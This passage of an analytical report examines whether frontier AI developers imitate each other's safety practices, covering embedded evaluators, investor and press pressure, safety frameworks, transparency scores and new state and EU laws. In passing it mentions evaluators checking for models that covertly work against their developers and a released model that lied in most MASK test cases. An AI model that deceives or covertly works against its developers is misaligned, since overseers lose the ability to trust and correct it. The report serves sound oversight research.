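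Matching works less well for a slowdown than for evaluators. Suppose two developers would each train more slowly if the other did, but neither wants to be the only one. A contract could reassure both, but without one, one developer has to slow down first without knowing whether the other will follow. Publicly offering to slow down if a rival does the same might be risky too, because a regulator could see the offer as an attempt to reach an agreement. Amodei accepted that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Gomez opposed his idea of antitrust waivers for leading developers, because it would let a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules.

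### What the promise had become by the end of November

Anthropic was the first to put evaluators in place. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

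Anthropic seems to have negotiated these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, still needs the company's approval to publish.

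OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November it named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
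- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Altman had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to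 other employees, that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The rules on publication are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The similarity may come from the evaluators' own demands rather than from OpenAI copying Anthropic. On 14 October METR had asked developers in general for timely publication and openness about redactions. Apollo had published its own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* two weeks earlier and considers the right to describe its limits essential.

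Fear of leaks may have led some of Andersen's former clients to avoid a rival's auditor. The same fear could help explain why Anthropic keeps the design of its models off limits, but it has not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from using the same evaluator, METR.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on the standard. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Altman's promise, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A visit of six weeks or four months does not meet the recommendation for continuous assessment. Anthropic's promise of permanent access comes closer, but METR's team had been there for less than seven weeks by the end of November.

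OpenAI presented its programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise, and he fears that the company is retreating from it. The Accord is much easier to satisfy than the promise because it does not require employee-like access. Its signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

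The Accord also makes it harder to tell how much effect Anthropic's example had, because after 29 September OpenAI needed an outside evaluator whether or not it wanted to match Anthropic. OpenAI had also worked with outsiders before. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its use of third-party assessments, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that it let three outside researchers work on site for a total of six days after the Hugging Face attack. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week of the November announcement, too late to have prompted agreements that must have taken weeks to negotiate.

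OpenAI would therefore probably have used more outside evaluators even without Anthropic's example. That example most likely led OpenAI to host evaluators for weeks or months at a time, and it gave critics a public promise to measure the result against. It did not lead OpenAI to offer the access Altman had described.

| Company | Response to Amodei's essay | Specific promise | Practice by the end of November |
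|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its chief executive wrote it | Permanent, employee-like access for evaluators | METR's team has this access; other evaluators have less |
| OpenAI | Agreed | The same access as at Anthropic | Pilots with four organisations, on narrower terms |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed its direction | An outside evaluator, under the Accord | Apparently no embedded evaluators; restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon |
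| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed it | An outside evaluator, under the Accord | Unclear |
| Meta | Zuckerberg doubted the need for a joint slowdown | An outside evaluator, under the Accord | Delayed a model before the essay; evaluators unclear |

Google was already trying another form of outside evaluation before the essay. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results more trustworthy. If Google expands this work, it will be continuing its own project rather than matching Anthropic's.

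Executives' public positions on slowing down were also a poor guide to what their companies did. Hassabis endorsed the essay, but 18 days later Google introduced a new frontier model, with restrictions. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown after Meta had voluntarily delayed a model.

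## How do investors, press attention, status and disclosure affect which developers copy?

Meta could delay its Muse model and still pay its bills, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on outside investors, who might object to a delay or reward one. Differences like this may help explain why developers that watch the same rivals copy different practices. Press attention, status and disclosure could also affect what developers copy, and each could lead a developer to imitate a rival's caution or its haste.

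### Investors can reward speed or safety

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the investors and computing companies behind the most expensive models would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, so a developer that began by putting safety first would have to behave like its profit-seeking rivals or lose the money it needed to keep up. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher connects this argument with Holden Karnofsky's explanation of why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Karnofsky said that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

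Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because it is awkward for his own company. But the pressure he describes came from competitors who would keep building if the company slowed down, and a developer with no outside investors would face that pressure too. Hermle and Leicht inferred the role of investors. A shareholder's letter or board minutes would be better evidence for that inference.

Shareholders in a listed company can react within hours. On 8 February 2023, two days after Google announced Bard, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8%, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. An advertisement had shown Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Microsoft had demonstrated its Bing chatbot the day before, so investors may also have worried that Google was falling behind.

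Google's managers could therefore have concluded that they should either test more carefully or hurry. They released Bard to the public six weeks later, over the objections of two Google reviewers. The fall in the share price did not make Google hold back for long, and it did not start the rush, because Google had already declared its "code red" in December.

By September 2026, however, investors seemed to favor safety. Anthropic planned to go public later that year at a target valuation of $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that safety credibility was "the thing public investors are being asked to pay for", and that Amodei's call for a slower pace reinforced that credibility. Altman, who had postponed OpenAI's listing because of its safety work, said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

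Milanesi was interpreting events from outside, and TheWrap does not report that any shareholder demanded more caution. A company can also postpone a share sale without slowing development. If she is right, though, investors will mostly encourage developers to copy kinds of caution that outsiders can recognise. Altman matched Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators within hours, and hosting evaluators costs far less than training models more slowly.

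A developer that can fund itself isn't necessarily patient. Google and Meta can both pay for AI research from their other businesses, but in July 2026 both raised their planned capital spending for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, largely on AI infrastructure.

### When did press attention change anything?

Press coverage helps determine which developer is the visible leader, and journalists can push its rivals to say whether they will follow its example, though rivals can ignore them. TheWrap asked Meta and DeepSeek about Amodei's proposal, and neither replied.

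Press coverage can come shortly before a change without causing it. Amodei published his essay three days after Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, warned about the dangers of AI. TheWrap suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to calm the alarm before selling its shares. Amodei gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, and he may well have started writing the nearly 4,000-word essay before Coxon spoke.

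In a smaller case, Google released an upgrade on 12 February 2026 to Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. The upgrade scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, therefore asked whether Google had published any. Google replied that the old evaluations still applied, and later said that it had carried out additional ones.

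A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects this was the model behind Deep Think all along. The card appeared after the questions, but Google must already have been preparing to release the model, so the questions probably made little difference.

Criticism had even less visible effect on OpenAI that month. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the rule applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the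 release.

Some organisations publish rankings to attract this kind of attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on safety in July. The institute, a non-profit, says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the finding. The institute asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. Two months later, Amodei offered outside evaluators and a slower pace instead.

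The best evidence that outside attention can change what companies do comes from an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have used since 2023 to score developers on how much they disclose. The first edition attracted press coverage. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Every company they had also scored in 2023 published something new. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted for the third edition agreed to take part. One that declined said its team was too busy.

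Besides publishing a ranking, the researchers sent each company a list of what was missing and discussed the scores with its staff. Companies could raise their scores by publishing information they already had. Press attention alone gives companies a less specific idea of what to change, and the changes often take more resources.

### Do newer developers copy the leaders to be taken seriously?

A newer developer might adopt the leaders' policies so that customers and governments take it seriously, or it might present itself as an alternative to the leaders. xAI has mostly adopted the form of these policies without much of the substance. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that was largely placeholders, and it finished the document in August, six months after its own deadline.

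Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the two versions of xAI's framework and found that xAI had dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and had changed "would" to "may" in many places. It had also removed specific danger thresholds, including those for cyberattacks, which Grok 4, released in July, exceeded.

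xAI did keep one clear limit. It would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model for programmers. Its next model that Gallagher mentions scored 49%. This looks like decoupling, though xAI has not ignored safety altogether. It published the steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best such description in any framework.

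Meta has conformed more, but its framework starts with disasters to prevent and works out how an AI model could cause them, instead of sorting models into safety levels as Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score for this kind of analysis, and OpenAI has acknowledged borrowing from it. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026, partly because it had published a more detailed framework. The institute links the wave of new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines are a more likely reason for Meta's timing than a wish to resemble Anthropic.

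DeepSeek has not published a framework and seems to pay little attention to the American leaders' safety policies. It discloses much the same things as Alibaba, and Wan and colleagues gave the two companies the same mark on 88 of 100 questions. DeepSeek may be following Alibaba, or both may be responding to Chinese law and to the same programmers, who care more about being able to download a model than about a safety policy.

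Mistral, a French developer, comes closest to defining itself against the leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's executives consistently play down the most serious risks of AI and sometimes dismiss them. The company promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but has not done so, and it came last in the index. This does not seem to have stopped it from finding customers who want a European supplier.

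Leaders can also move towards the practices of lower-ranked companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed this and, like xAI and Mistral, began to look for defence partnerships. They may have feared losing contracts to rivals with fewer scruples. But in most cases the customer was the same government, so its demand explains the change at least as well as imitation does.

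The leaders have also echoed each other on pausing. Before the July index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them would slow or pause only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. A company can copy that position without committing to stop alone, and one that refused might look less responsible than its peers.

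### What the new laws make visible

Rivals can copy only what they can see or find out privately. Three new sets of rules give them more to look at.

| Rule | When it applies | What developers must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company, and follow it | The public |
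| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public |
| European Union's AI Act | From August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 | Publish a summary of the data used to train a model | The public |
| European Union's code of practice, one way to comply with the AI Act | For companies that sign it | Give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria | Mainly the EU's AI Office, since the code only encourages publication |

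The European code therefore gives a rival less to copy than the American laws do, although it has more requirements for what a framework contains. A signatory such as Mistral can comply without competitors learning anything about its safety practices. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by late 2025.

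The code can still make published policies more alike. Wan and colleagues point out that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework and that the code lists the same danger. If other signatories add it too, the code will be the common cause, but an outsider who didn't know about the code could easily think they had copied Google.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. When Gallagher was writing, Anthropic reportedly had revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine for a violation equaled about half an hour of revenue. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break.

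Anthropic got around this problem by publishing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. It was much less detailed than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Gallagher expects the rest of the industry to follow. OpenAI's separate governance framework came later, which is consistent with copying. But the law gave both companies the same reason to keep their detailed promises out of a legally binding document, so each could have chosen this approach independently.

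Publishing a policy also lets rivals study its exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did not have equivalent ones. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision, but according to Stelling and colleagues, the third lets the company consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models. Google DeepMind may have copied the idea from Anthropic and OpenAI, or taken it from the Frontier Model Forum. All three companies belong to this industry body, which has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

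Developers also try to influence the laws. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported. OpenAI was matching Anthropic's support for regulation, but with a bill that would demand less of developers.

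### What rivals can still not see

The December 2025 transparency index was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies had made public. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several questions harder. Only 9 of the 100 questions were the same as the year before, so the drop in scores overstates the decline in transparency. But some companies did become more secretive. Among the six companies that all three editions covered, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

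Companies' disclosures make some practices easier to copy than others. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Only three showed how well their safeguards worked. A developer can therefore see clearly that a rival has built a more capable model, but often cannot tell whether the rival tested it properly. It may also see that a rival uses a certain safeguard without knowing whether it works. An information cascade can start under these conditions.

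Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and they received the same mark on 85 questions. If each had chosen at random what to disclose, they would have matched on only about 51. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, with two exceptions. Some of this agreement isn't evidence that one copied the other, because nearly all companies do the same thing on some questions. For example, every company publishes its terms of use, and almost none gives details of its training data. Amazon and Google also matched on 82 questions.

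The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked fourth through eighth. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that well-known companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, concern for status encourages these companies to disclose about as much as their peers, but no more.

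The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), are less prominent in frontier AI and sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask what went into the model. Business customers like this seem to encourage disclosure more than prominence does. The difference in customers may also explain why the prominent companies have not copied IBM, since many of their users are consumers who would make little use of the information.

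### Comparing the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group SaferAI, give the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions about them, with these four areas weighted equally. One or two researchers gave each framework its initial scores, from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

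The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table combines some of these scores with the results of the two indexes.

| Developer | Ownership in 2025 | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Transparency, out of 100 (2025) | Safety grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 34% | 49% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 33% | 35% | 35 | C |
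| Meta | Listed | 21% | 15% | 31 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Listed, through Alphabet | 20% | 12% | 41 | C |
| Microsoft | Listed | 18% | 25% | Not scored | Not graded |
| Amazon | Listed | 18% | 21% | 39 | Not graded |
| xAI | Private | 16% | 16% | 14 | F |
| DeepSeek | Private | No framework | No framework | 32 | F |

A developer that copied the best promise any of the twelve developers had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is fairly strong evidence that developers do not routinely copy each other's most cautious commitments. Some gap would remain even among keen imitators, because the 54% combines the best of twelve documents and a promise that suits one company may not suit another. But the gap is largest in governance, where copying the best promises would score 75% and the median is 20%. Copying should also be easiest there, because banks and airlines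 have used risk committees and internal audits for decades.

OpenAI has a standing group of safety advisers, and no other company scored above 25% for having one. Only Anthropic describes a senior executive specifically responsible for its safety framework. Only G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal risk committee of managers. These arrangements are all public, and a rival could set up its own within months.

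Microsoft and Amazon are long-established listed companies with large compliance departments, yet they scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance. Stelling and colleagues offer three possible explanations: governing frontier AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance, large companies may not have written their existing practices into their frameworks, and companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to promise much.

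The explanation about outside pressure does not fit Google DeepMind and Meta, which attract much attention but scored only 12% and 15% on governance. It seems more likely that large companies have left existing practices out of their frameworks. Microsoft, for example, says its framework is subject to its general internal audits. If internal audit departments do check AI decisions, the low scores partly reflect what the companies chose to write down.

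The scores have other weaknesses. They measure promises, and a company that does not expect to build a very dangerous model can easily make strong ones. G42 came third overall, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before it dropped its pause commitment. Rankings also depend on what researchers assess. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, while the Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind the better grade.

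### Open and closed, listed and private

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, while others keep their models on their own servers. In the transparency index, five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 and eight closed ones averaged 35. The difference comes mostly from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

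Open and closed developers also disclose different things. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each answered three-quarters of the questions about the model itself, such as its size and design, while Google and OpenAI answered none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more than the three open developers about risks and safeguards. An imitator can therefore learn more about technology from the open developers and more about safety practices from OpenAI and Anthropic.

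Open developers cannot copy every safety practice. Amodei argues that a company that has released a model for download can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. An open developer that doesn't follow Anthropic in restricting a release may therefore be keeping to its business model rather than rejecting Anthropic's example. Axios notes that closed developers benefit when politicians worry about open models. That shared interest is enough to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have given politicians similar warnings.

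Comparing listed companies with private ones gives contradictory results. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the six private companies with frameworks scored 21% on average, and the six listed ones scored 17%. In the transparency index, the listed companies averaged 46 and the private ones 37, if xAI counts as private, though the researchers grouped it with the listed companies. Without IBM, the listed average falls to 34. We can't infer much about investors from either comparison, because one or two unusual companies determine the result.

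The private companies' framework scores vary more, from 8% to 34%, than those of the listed companies, which range from 10% to 21%. Foucault and Frésard's finding that firms differentiate themselves more after going public might suggest the opposite, but they studied business strategy. Lawyers at large listed companies may also be more careful about what the companies publish.

### Too few companies to separate the causes

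Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest framework scores of the twelve developers, and both were private companies. If ownership had no effect, the top two would still both be private about 23% of the time. Both companies also depend on investors, attract heavy press coverage, keep their best models closed and employ many safety researchers. Any of these, or their founders' beliefs, could explain their scores.

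There are too few developers for statistical methods to solve this problem. If investors, press attention, status and disclosure were each either strong or weak, they could combine in 16 ways. With only about ten frontier developers, many combinations would have no example and others would have only one. The comparisons can rule out simple claims, such as that listed companies are always more transparent or that famous developers always promise more, but they cannot show how much any one influence matters.

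Following one company over time would help more, because its founders, culture and business model mostly stay the same. If Anthropic goes public, researchers could check whether it then matches rivals' release dates more closely, and whether that change is larger than any change at OpenAI while OpenAI remains private. New York's RAISE Act allows a similar test. If developers copy better when they can see more, the frameworks they publish after January 2027 should start to have details in common that the law does not require, with those details appearing first in one company's framework and then in its closest competitors'.
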